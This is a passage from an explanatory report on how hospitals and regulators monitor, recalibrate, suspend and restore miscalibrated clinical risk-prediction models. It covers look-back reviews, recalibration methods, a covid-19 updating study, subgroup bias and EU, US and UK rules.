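Even with weekly checks, the 30-day wait for outcomes leaves about 2,000 predictions in doubt. (One week's patients are also too few for a reliable verdict, as the section on choosing the band showed.)

Clinical laboratories have long faced the same problem. They regularly test control materials whose correct values they know, and a bad result casts doubt on the patient results since the last good control test. The US rule, given in FindLaw's *§ 42.493.1282 Standard*, requires the laboratory to evaluate all of those patient results to determine whether the problem affected them. The procedure manual must also state in advance what staff will do when a control fails, according to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

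In *Questions on Patient re-testing after being out-of-control*, Westgard (2023) explains why few laboratories retest every specimen after a failed control, although in theory they should. Laboratories used to hold back a batch of results until the controls had passed, but they now release results continuously and in much larger numbers. The rule requires them to evaluate results, which doesn't automatically mean retesting, and the international standard ISO 15189 refers only to "relevant" samples. Some laboratories therefore "walk back". They retest the last ten specimens, stop if the new values agree with the old ones, and otherwise retest the ten before those. Others retest only specimens with abnormal results, or only those with results close to a decision limit. Westgard calls ten a rule of thumb, and advises laboratories to document their policy and their reasons for it.

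Rechecking past outputs in batches of ten, working backward, wouldn't work for predicted risks. A laboratory can retest a specimen and compare the two values, but a hospital learns only whether each patient returned. The chance that none of ten patients returns is 35% if each has a true risk of 10%, and still 20% if the true risk is 15%. The hospital would need batches of hundreds to distinguish the two reliably.

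Staff can still apply the idea of a decision limit by rescoring the doubtful cases with a corrected model and reviewing those for which the recommended action changes. Here the corrected risk is 15%, so all 4,000 patients should have had a visit instead of a phone call. By contrast, when the disease in the earlier example became more common, the correct risks rose from 5% to 7.7% and from 30% to 40.5%. If doctors treat everyone above 20%, no treatment decision changes, although O/E was 1.42. Reviewing only the "abnormal" results, meaning the patients with high predicted risks, would be a mistake for a model that underestimates risk, because most of the patients harmed had low predicted risks.

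A passed check doesn't prove that earlier outputs were sound. *Recovering From an Out-of-Control Condition*, by Parvin, Yundt-Pacheco and Williams, describes a sodium test whose controls had been high but still acceptable before one failed. The hospital has a similar problem with its persistence rule. If the model breaches the band slightly in March and May but passes in April, the rule stops it on 30 June. Counting from April's pass would leave 4,000 predictions to review, but the model may have passed by chance, so the hospital should count from 1 March and review 8,000.

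Staff should start with the newest cases. On 30 April, about half of the returns expected among April's patients have not happened yet, and a visit can still prevent some of them. It is too late to prevent returns among March's patients, but the hospital may need to correct budgets or reports that used the predictions for those patients.

### Quarantine and records

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), proposes but does not test a similar procedure for experiments that AI systems choose and robots carry out. The laboratory mixes reference materials with its real samples and declares a trigger before the run starts, such as a limit on a control chart. If the trigger fires, the system pauses, quarantines all observations since the last valid check, recalibrates, and measures the references again before it resumes. The laboratory then reports which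 records it invalidated and whether its conclusions change without them.

Operators keep quarantined records on file. If a laboratory deletes failed runs, its remaining data cover only the conditions in which the equipment worked. If high readings are more likely to pass the check, the average of the accepted readings will be too high. A hospital that deleted records from the months when its model was outside the band would also lose the data it needs to find the cause and repair the model. Reviewing old results need not overturn all of them. Xu and colleagues mention A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, where reanalysis found four of 40 reported successes inconclusive.

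A look-back is possible only if the operator kept the right records from the start. Adapted from the longer list that Xu and colleagues give for experiments, the hospital's might be:

| Record | What staff can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Patient, time and prediction | Which outputs are in doubt |
| Model version, settings and inputs as received | What a corrected model would have predicted |
| Recommended action and actual action | Who received the wrong care |
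| Outcome and the date it became known | How large the error was, and for whom |
| Patients covered by each check, and its result | When the doubtful period began |
| Faults, overrides and who approved them | What may have caused the error |

The action taken needs its own entry because it can differ from the recommended one. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a robot instructed to dispense 200 microlitres sometimes delivers only 188. In the hospital, a nurse may phone a patient who never answers.

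### Choosing the smallest sufficient repair

The simplest repair, an intercept update, adds a constant to every log-odds. It is enough when only the prevalence has changed, but it can be misleading after other changes. In the earlier example of a new drug, the model predicts 5% for 800 patients and 30% for 200, but the drug has cut the second group's true risk to 15%. An intercept update lowers the predictions to 3.3% and 21.8%. The expected total then matches the 70 events that occur, so O/E is 1.00 even though both predictions are wrong. Doctors who treat everyone above 20% would keep treating the second group.

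Logistic recalibration also updates the slope, which gives 5% and 15% and corrects both groups. Flexible recalibration fits a curve instead of a straight line and is used for errors like those Ebrahim found in the diabetes model.

None of these methods can separate patients who have the same prediction. If older patients with a predicted risk of 10% now have a true risk of 15%, while younger ones still have 10%, the operator has to retrain the model, perhaps with new inputs. The operator can otherwise retire the model, which is reasonable if there are too few outcomes to support a repair or if a simple rule now works as well.

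A closed test procedure chooses among the repairs by comparing the most thorough one with each simpler option in order, starting with no change, and stopping at the first that fits about as well. Suppose the hospital has outcomes for 2,000 patients after the new drug arrives, with event rates of exactly 5% and 15%, and the most thorough repair it considers is updating both the intercept and the slope. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much better one model fits than another, is 49 for this repair against the unchanged model (significant above 6.0) and 24 against the intercept update (significant above 3.8). The procedure therefore updates both the intercept and the slope. If the disease had only become more common, the procedure would usually have stopped at the intercept update.

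Jenkins and colleagues suggest building such a procedure into monitoring systems, but note that it sometimes re-estimates every coefficient even when the sample is small. They also warn that re-estimating them all isn't always wise. Where survival is steadily improving, for example, developers can estimate the effects of the inputs from all the data and use recent patients' data to adjust only the overall level of risk.

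Operators have reason to limit updates, because an update fits chance variation along with real change. Suppose the hospital's original model is perfectly calibrated, but the hospital replaces its prediction every month with the latest monthly return rate. The next check compares two noisy counts, so the standard deviation of O/E rises from 0.067 to 0.095, and the model breaches its band in about 11% of checks instead of 2.5%. Averaging over a whole year lowers this to about 3%, but the predictions then follow a real change slowly. For the 200 patients a month aged 80 and over, refitting to a single month would move a correct prediction outside the band nearly half the time.

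### Updating through the covid-19 pandemic

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* compared the options using records of 34,912 covid-19 patients admitted to Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, between March 2020 and spring 2022. Three models predicted whether a patient would survive for 28 days: Northwell's own linear calculator, a logistic regression, and XGBoost, which combined many decision trees.

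After development, the study followed 25,677 patients using a window of 2,000 that moved forward 500 patients at a time. It updated a model whenever the integrated calibration index (ICI), the average distance between the smoothed calibration curve and perfect calibration, exceeded 0.03. The table gives the ICI over the whole period.

| Update | Northwell calculator | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
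|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.109 |
| Intercept | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| All coefficients re-estimated | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Extended re-estimation | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

Most of the improvement came from updating the intercept. That is plausible, because survival was 12 percentage points higher among the later patients than the earlier ones (89% versus 77%), about the same as the average error without updates. The more thorough updates added little, and some made performance worse. Extended re-estimation reduced XGBoost's AUROC from 0.762 to 0.736, while an intercept update left it at 0.759. Updating the logistic regression at every step, regardless of its calibration, gave an ICI of 0.024, worse than any of the updates made only when triggered. The study chose logistic recalibration for the first two models and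 an intercept update for XGBoost, partly because these need fewer patients.

The figures probably make all the updated models look somewhat better than they are. They pool two years, so predictions that were too high in one wave and too low in the next could partly cancel out. The pandemic also suited simple repairs unusually well, because survival improved so much that most of the error was in the overall level of risk.

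### Updating and differences between groups

An update that improves calibration across the whole population can worsen it for a minority. Suppose 910 of 1,000 patients are men and the model predicts a 10% risk for everyone. The true risk has risen to 12% for men but is still 10% for women. The overall O/E is 1.18, and an intercept update raises every prediction to 11.8%. O/E is then 1.02 for men but 0.85 for women, at the edge of the hospital's band, although the original predictions for women were right.

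The surgical study in *Emerging algorithmic bias* had about this share of men. It covered 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals, and its models were trained on cases from 2013. Over the next ten years, a monitor of overall calibration triggered the updates, and a test was used to select the mildest adequate option, ranging from no change to flexible recalibration. The study compared men with women and Black patients with White patients every quarter.

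In the original models, the gap in accuracy between men and women grew for all three outcomes. The updates affected it differently each time:

| Predicted outcome | Updates in ten years | Accuracy gap between the sexes, with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | Grew less |
| Readmission | 6 | Returned almost to its first size |
| Pneumonia | 4 | Grew as much as before |

The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating the model improved its accuracy for both groups but didn't close the gap.

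The results for calibration differed from those for accuracy. The original pneumonia model's calibration stayed about the same for women and worsened for men, so the gap between the sexes narrowed. Updates improved calibration more for men than for women, and in later years the gap was wider than it was without updates. Nobody benefits when a gap narrows because predictions for men get worse, so this is hardly an argument against updating. The results do support comparing each group's calibration with its own declared band before and after every update.

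The paper describes the study as exploratory. It tested many trends without correcting for multiple comparisons, and its results for women were less precise because it included fewer women than men. Calibration gaps by race were mostly stable, with or without updates.

### Automatic recalibration or finding the cause

The bedside system in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* recalibrates itself to each hospital when a rolling check detects drift. Franck and colleagues accept that an operator can recalibrate on recent data and carry on, but think it is probably better to ask experts in the field what happened. Possible causes include a model update without recalibration, a change in the season, weather or time of day, and kinds of object that were not in the training data.

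The argument for automating updates is that they can happen sooner. Jenkins and colleagues point out that by the time a scheduled update corrects a model, its errors may already have harmed patients. In the covid-19 study, survival changed within months, and a monitor with a simple update rule kept up with the change.

Automatic updates are risky because they adjust the model for every discrepancy, even when the model isn't wrong. If coders miss one return in five, the recorded O/E falls to 0.80, and the system lowers the hospital's predictions from 10% to 8%. Phoning isn't worthwhile below 8.5%, so the hospital stops phoning patients whose risk hasn't changed. The same would happen if treatment had prevented the missing returns. After the update, O/E is close to 1 again, so the monitor shows nothing wrong.

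Results from the bedside system suggest this risk is real. A model that used only 29 inputs about how staff documented and managed patients, with no physiological measurements, reached an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.816 for the full system. Predictions that depend partly on staff habits could go wrong when those habits change, and an automatic correction would hide the reason. The evaluation was retrospective, so it doesn't show how the recalibration behaves in a working hospital.

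A hospital could combine the two approaches by automating only small intercept updates. For example, it might let the system change the predicted odds by up to 5% a month and 15% in total, and require an investigation before any larger change. It should also keep calculating O/E for the original, uncorrected model, because a long series of small updates could otherwise hide a large change. An operator can agree on such limits in advance as part of a plan for permitted changes.

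### Return to service

A repaired model needs to pass a check on data that played no part in the repair. If staff raise the prediction to 15% to match March's 300 returns, March's O/E becomes exactly 1, whatever happens to later patients. They can test the correction on April's patients instead, whose outcomes are complete on 30 May. Because March's count is uncertain, a successfully repaired model would pass guarded acceptance on April alone only about 60% of the time. Testing on April and May together raises this to about 80%, but the model then can't return before 30 June.

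These figures assume that follow-up care stays the same. If nurses visit April's patients during the look-back, or all patients from May onwards, the hospital has to either correct for the effect of the visits or base its test on later patients who receive only a phone call.

If the investigation finds that the model's predictions were right and the records were wrong, operators can return the model to use unchanged once the corrected outcomes put it back inside its band. The decision is harder if they find no cause. Under US guidance that Westgard quotes, laboratories must identify why a control failed and correct the problem before they resume testing patients. CMS, the US agency that oversees clinical laboratories, tells them to repeat an instrument's calibration if a calibration check fails, and to take and document further action if problems remain. A hospital may never learn why more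 patients are returning. It could still restore the model on good fresh evidence, but it would be wise to check more often at first.

The monitor has to restart with the repaired model. A CUSUM goes back to zero and an e-process to 1, because the old value describes predictions that the hospital no longer uses. A rolling window needs either new patients or old patients rescored with the new version. Each restart also adds another chance of a false alarm. If each new e-process has a 5% chance of ever raising one, ten of them have up to a 40% chance of raising at least one, so an operator who expects many repairs should divide the 5% among the e-processes.

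The decision to return the model to service belongs in the same record as the invalidation. The entry should state who made the decision, the version and its permitted use, the cause or that nobody found one, the data and result of the new test, and when approval expires. It should also give the outcome of the look-back, including how many of the 4,000 patients staff reviewed and how many they could still help.

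## What laws and supervisors require

None of the rules in this section would have required the hospital to declare a calibration band. Legislators and supervisors generally expect organisations to check that a model performs well enough, but let them choose how to measure performance. An organisation can therefore choose a measure of ranking such as AUROC, which is no lower when all of a model's odds are half what they should be.

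| Regime | What organisations declare | Who monitors | Who acts on a problem | Is calibration named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy levels and metrics | Provider and deployer | Provider corrects or withdraws the system; deployer suspends use if people are at risk | Not in the relevant articles |
| US medical devices | Planned changes, if the manufacturer wants approval in advance | Mainly the manufacturer | Mainly the manufacturer | Not as a general requirement |
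| UK medical devices | Evidence that the device performs as intended | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Not as a general requirement |
| US bank guidance | The bank's own performance thresholds | Bank | People the bank has made responsible | Only "recalibration", as a repair |

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, who use them. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include systems for credit assessment and employment, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Suppose the hospital bought its model from a software company, and the model counts as a high-risk medical device.

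Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (Future of Life Institute, *Article 15*). The provider must also declare the system's accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*). The company could declare an O/E between 0.85 and 1.15 for adults leaving medical wards, which would come close to a declared band. But it could instead declare only an AUROC, which does not measure calibration. A hospital that cares about probabilities should therefore ask for a calibration measure before it buys the model.

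The choice matters because the hospital must monitor the system on the basis of those instructions. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to suspend use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay.

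This test concerns harm, so it differs from checking whether the model has left its band. If O/E rises to 1.50 and patients who need a home visit get only a phone call, the hospital probably has to suspend use. If O/E falls to 0.80, the model has also left its band, but the result is unnecessary phone calls by nurses, which pose little danger to anyone's health. The hospital might also have to suspend a model that is inside its overall band, for example because it badly underestimates risk for patients aged 80 and over.

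Article 72 requires the company itself to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act (SpringLex, *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems*, 2024). If the company has reason to think that it doesn't, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately. An O/E of 1.50 would be strong evidence of non-compliance if the instructions declared an O/E below 1.15. If they declared only an AUROC, the company could more easily argue that the model still performs as declared.

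Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. *Deployer Obligations Apply*, an unofficial guide from Applied Operations Protocols, gives the usual deadline as 15 days, with 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement. Incident reporting isn't well suited to miscalibration, which is visible only in totals. When 300 patients return instead of the predicted 200, nobody can tell which 100 are the excess, because each return looks like one that could have happened anyway.

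### When the EU duties begin

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The postponed duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as credit and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date risked increasing costs significantly.

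The new dates cover Articles 15, 20 and 26. Articles 72 and 73, which require providers to monitor systems and report incidents, are in a different chapter of the Act. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus did not change the general start date of 2 August 2026, so these duties formally already apply. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The most natural reading is that providers have nothing to monitor under Article 72 until December 2027.

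The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The change lets providers adapt monitoring to their own organisations, but a mandatory template could have required every plan to include a calibration measure.

The Act's duties will apply to a high-risk system that a provider puts on the market before the relevant start date only if the system's design later changes significantly. This exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

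This exemption could discourage repairs. Suppose the company sells the hospital its model in 2027 and the model leaves its band in 2029. The exemption continues if the company leaves the model alone, but if it retrains the model with new inputs, it may have to meet all the requirements for a new system. An intercept update seems too small to count as a significant change in design, but the Omnibus does not settle the question.

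### Medical devices in the United States and Britain

A US manufacturer may need new approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it changes a device significantly, which could delay the repair of a miscalibrated model by months. The predetermined change control plan mentioned earlier avoids this. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI devices, from December 2024, recommends three parts:

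- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

For the hospital's model, a plan might allow the manufacturer to refit the intercept after two breaches within three months. The protocol could require testing the refitted model on 4,600 patients whose data were not used in the refit. With that many patients, a calibrated model has a 90% chance of passing guarded acceptance. The protocol could also set the conditions for restoring the old version. Extending the model to children would probably fall outside the plan.

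A plan of this kind permits the manufacturer to repair a model, but it doesn't ensure that anybody notices when the model needs repair. US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, which raises the same difficulty as Article 73. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, including what should trigger a response, but the request created no new duties.

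In Britain, manufacturers must show that a device performs as intended throughout its lifecycle. Rotalinti and colleagues consider this the most relevant requirement for drift. Rules in force since June 2025 also require manufacturers to run a post-market surveillance system. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports predetermined change control plans, and in 2023 it published joint principles for these plans with the FDA and Health Canada. Under these principles, a plan should be limited to specific changes and be based on evidence.

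Neither the general duty nor the principles set a calibration limit. The review by Rotalinti and colleagues, which is not official guidance, shows how easily a monitoring plan can omit calibration. It suggests using accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, precision, recall, F1 score and AUROC to detect a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. None of these measures calibration directly, and a manufacturer who monitored only AUROC would have missed the decline in EuroSCORE's calibration.

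The review also uses "concept drift" more broadly than most statisticians do, to include deliberate changes to the threshold at which a model flags a patient. If a hospital starts flagging patients at a predicted risk of 15% instead of 20%, that counts as concept drift under the review's definition, even though the probabilities are as well calibrated as before. An operator who combines a regulatory report with a statistical monitor should check which meaning is used in each.

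### Guidance for US banks

In April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models with a common text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It comes closer than any other document in this section to describing a declared band. Under the guidance, a bank compares its model's outputs with real outcomes and looks for "persistent deviations outside of the banking organization's established performance thresholds". If it finds any, it considers adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model.

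The guidance leaves the thresholds to each bank. A bank whose model predicts loan defaults could choose an O/E between 0.85 and 1.15, a minimum AUROC, or both. The guidance also doesn't specify how long a deviation must last to count as persistent, or how soon the bank must respond. How often a bank monitors a model depends on factors such as the model's importance and how often new data arrive. The word "calibration" appears in the guidance only as part of "recalibration", which a bank may do after finding a problem.

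Banks should apply the same principles to models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code and training data secret, and they can check calibration without either. The guidance also recommends review by independent experts with enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. If a bank urgently needs a model it hasn't finished validating, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

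A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, which the company submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warns that this leaves a gap. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a model built from decision trees that a bank uses to estimate the risk of default on a loan application. It doesn't apply if the bank asks a generative language model to read the same application and state a probability, although the bank could use both numbers in the same way.

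The footnote adds that banks should use their ordinary risk management to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must therefore work out many of the problems of agentic AI themselves. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

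The guidance is voluntary, even for the models it covers. Regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The Basel backtests described earlier are much stricter, but they apply only to trading risk.

### How far practice follows

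The 9% figure given earlier for AI health tools with a surveillance plan appears to come from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024), which covered 692 devices that the FDA approved between 1995 and 2023. It found that 9.0% of the approval documents, or about 62, contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. That is a narrower criterion than having any surveillance plan. A manufacturer may monitor its device without describing a study in a public document, so the share with some kind of monitoring is probably higher. It is unknown how many of them check calibration.

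Hospitals also check models themselves, but not always. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias. These figures are weak evidence of continuing calibration monitoring, because a hospital could qualify with a single check, and an accuracy check need not include calibration. They do show that many hospitals had no local evidence of how well their models worked, even at the start.

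There is less evidence about what organisations do after a model fails. A 2026 FSB consultation on good practice includes case studies of financial firms that use AI. Certavixx Technologies points out that all are success stories, and that none describes a firm whose model crossed a threshold or that had to revalidate a model because the vendor had updated it. Firms have little reason to publicise such events, so the lack of published cases doesn't prove that they handle them badly. But other organisations have few public examples of how to withdraw a model.

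### Authorisation that can be withdrawn

Some researchers want organisations to need permission to use a high-risk model, and to lose that permission when the evidence no longer supports the model. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) compares this to an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. An authority would score each use of a system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with its users' goals, effects on third parties, human control, and ease of auditing. If every score met its threshold, the authority would issue a digital certificate stating the permitted use and an expiry date. It could suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident or when the model drifted, and hospitals and insurers could check the certificate's status at any time.

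A calibration band could be one of this scheme's conditions for keeping the certificate, but the scheme needs more work. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, so a more dangerous system would score higher and pass more easily. He presumably intends safer systems to score higher. In safety-critical uses, he also requires the lower end of each score's confidence interval to meet the threshold. This resembles guarded acceptance, for which one month of the hospital's patients would be too few. Saparning reports no trial of the scheme.

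*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a "Validity Case", a document in which an institution states what it claims a model's output means, what evidence supports the claim, and which uses the evidence permits. If the evidence fails to support the claim, the institution narrows the permitted use, gathers more evidence, withdraws the claim, or reconsiders decisions it has already made, which corresponds to a look-back.

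Their proposal also shows that a calibration band justifies little on its own. Suppose an employer's model gives an applicant a 40% chance of leaving within a year, and 40% of applicants with that prediction do leave. The prediction is calibrated, but it doesn't show that the applicant lacks diligence, because people also leave badly run workplaces. Mukundan and colleagues would require separate evidence of a lack of diligence. They build partly on a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already recommends that organisations respond when someone uses a system outside the conditions in which it was validated.

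Someone must also have the power to withdraw authorisation. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 adds that these people must be able to interrupt the system. This comes close to requiring a named person with authority to suspend the model, but a nurse who can stop the program on one ward may have no power to withdraw it from the whole hospital. The hospital can make clear who has that power by naming the senior doctor and a deputy in its declaration. Certavixx Technologies warns that human oversight can decay into routine approval, so the hospital should also practise a withdrawal occasionally.

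### Cost and gaming

Mistaken suspensions add to the cost of checks. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a perfectly calibrated model, and an authority suspends any model that falls outside its band for one month. Each model would breach its band by chance about once in 40 months, so the authority would mistakenly suspend about 300 models a year. At the £24,000 assumed earlier for each false invalidation, this would cost £7.2 million a year. If the authority instead waited for two breaches within three months, it would mistakenly suspend about 14 models a year, at a cost of about £340,000. The authority would therefore need to choose its decision rule much more carefully than a single hospital does.

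The history of the AI Act shows that legislators take such costs seriously, since the European Union justified the Omnibus partly by citing a compliance burden "heavier than expected". Certavixx Technologies suggests reducing the burden by repeating validation not on fixed dates but when something relevant changes, such as the model, its vendor or the population. This saves work on stable systems, but it would have missed the gradual improvement in surgery that made EuroSCORE obsolete, because no single event would have triggered a check. Each validation therefore still needs an expiry date, perhaps a distant one.

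Any official measure also gives people a reason to improve the number without improving the model. If a certificate depends on O/E, a company can pass by selling a model that predicts the average risk for everybody, or by choosing a period long enough for seasonal errors to cancel out. A hospital can also change the recorded outcomes by keeping returning patients under observation instead of admitting them, so that they don't count as returns.

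Saparning would protect the evidence with cryptographic fingerprints, which show whether anybody has altered a file but not whether the company chose a flattering measure or the hospital miscounted its returns. It would help more to fix the population, period and outcome in advance, require a measure of ranking alongside O/E, and have somebody independent check a sample of the outcomes. Certavixx Technologies also proposes that strength in one area should never compensate for certain failures, such as an untested emergency stop. An authority could apply the same principle to calibration, so that a high AUROC couldn't make up for probabilities outside the band.

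### Dividing responsibility between provider and deployer

A provider and a deployer can each see problems the other misses. Suppose ten hospitals of the same size use the company's model, and its O/E is 1.50 at one hospital and 1.00 at the others. The company's pooled data give an O/E of 1.05, which is inside the band, while the affected hospital sees 300 returns instead of the expected 200. If the true O/E is 1.20 everywhere, each hospital misses the problem in about 25% of months, while the company, with ten times as many patients, would miss it in fewer than 2%.

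The company and the hospitals that use its model therefore both have to monitor it, and the company needs the hospitals' outcome data to do so. Article 72 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in SpringLex, says this data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. This gives the company no clear right to demand every patient's outcome, and health records are subject to privacy law. The purchase contract should specify which outcomes the hospital will send, how often, and who pays for collecting them. It should also specify who may switch the model off, because the company may be the first to find a fault but doesn't know whether the hospital has enough nurses to manage without the model that day.

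Repairing a model can also shift legal responsibility. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so a hospital that retrains the company's model could take on all the company's duties. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider planned them and had them assessed from the start. A hospital that expects to recalibrate the model locally should therefore ask the company to include this in its original plan.

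The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows how the EU strengthened the original provider's duties in such cases. The original provider must tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give it access for testing. A company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must also agree in writing on the information and technical access it will provide. For a rented language model, that agreement could require notice before an update and continued access to the old version while the customer checks the new one.

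One exception may matter a great deal for language models. The original provider does not have to give the new provider documents or assistance if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the hospital ignored such a term and used a general chatbot to predict which patients will return, it could become responsible for a high-risk system without any right to the information it needs to keep that system calibrated.
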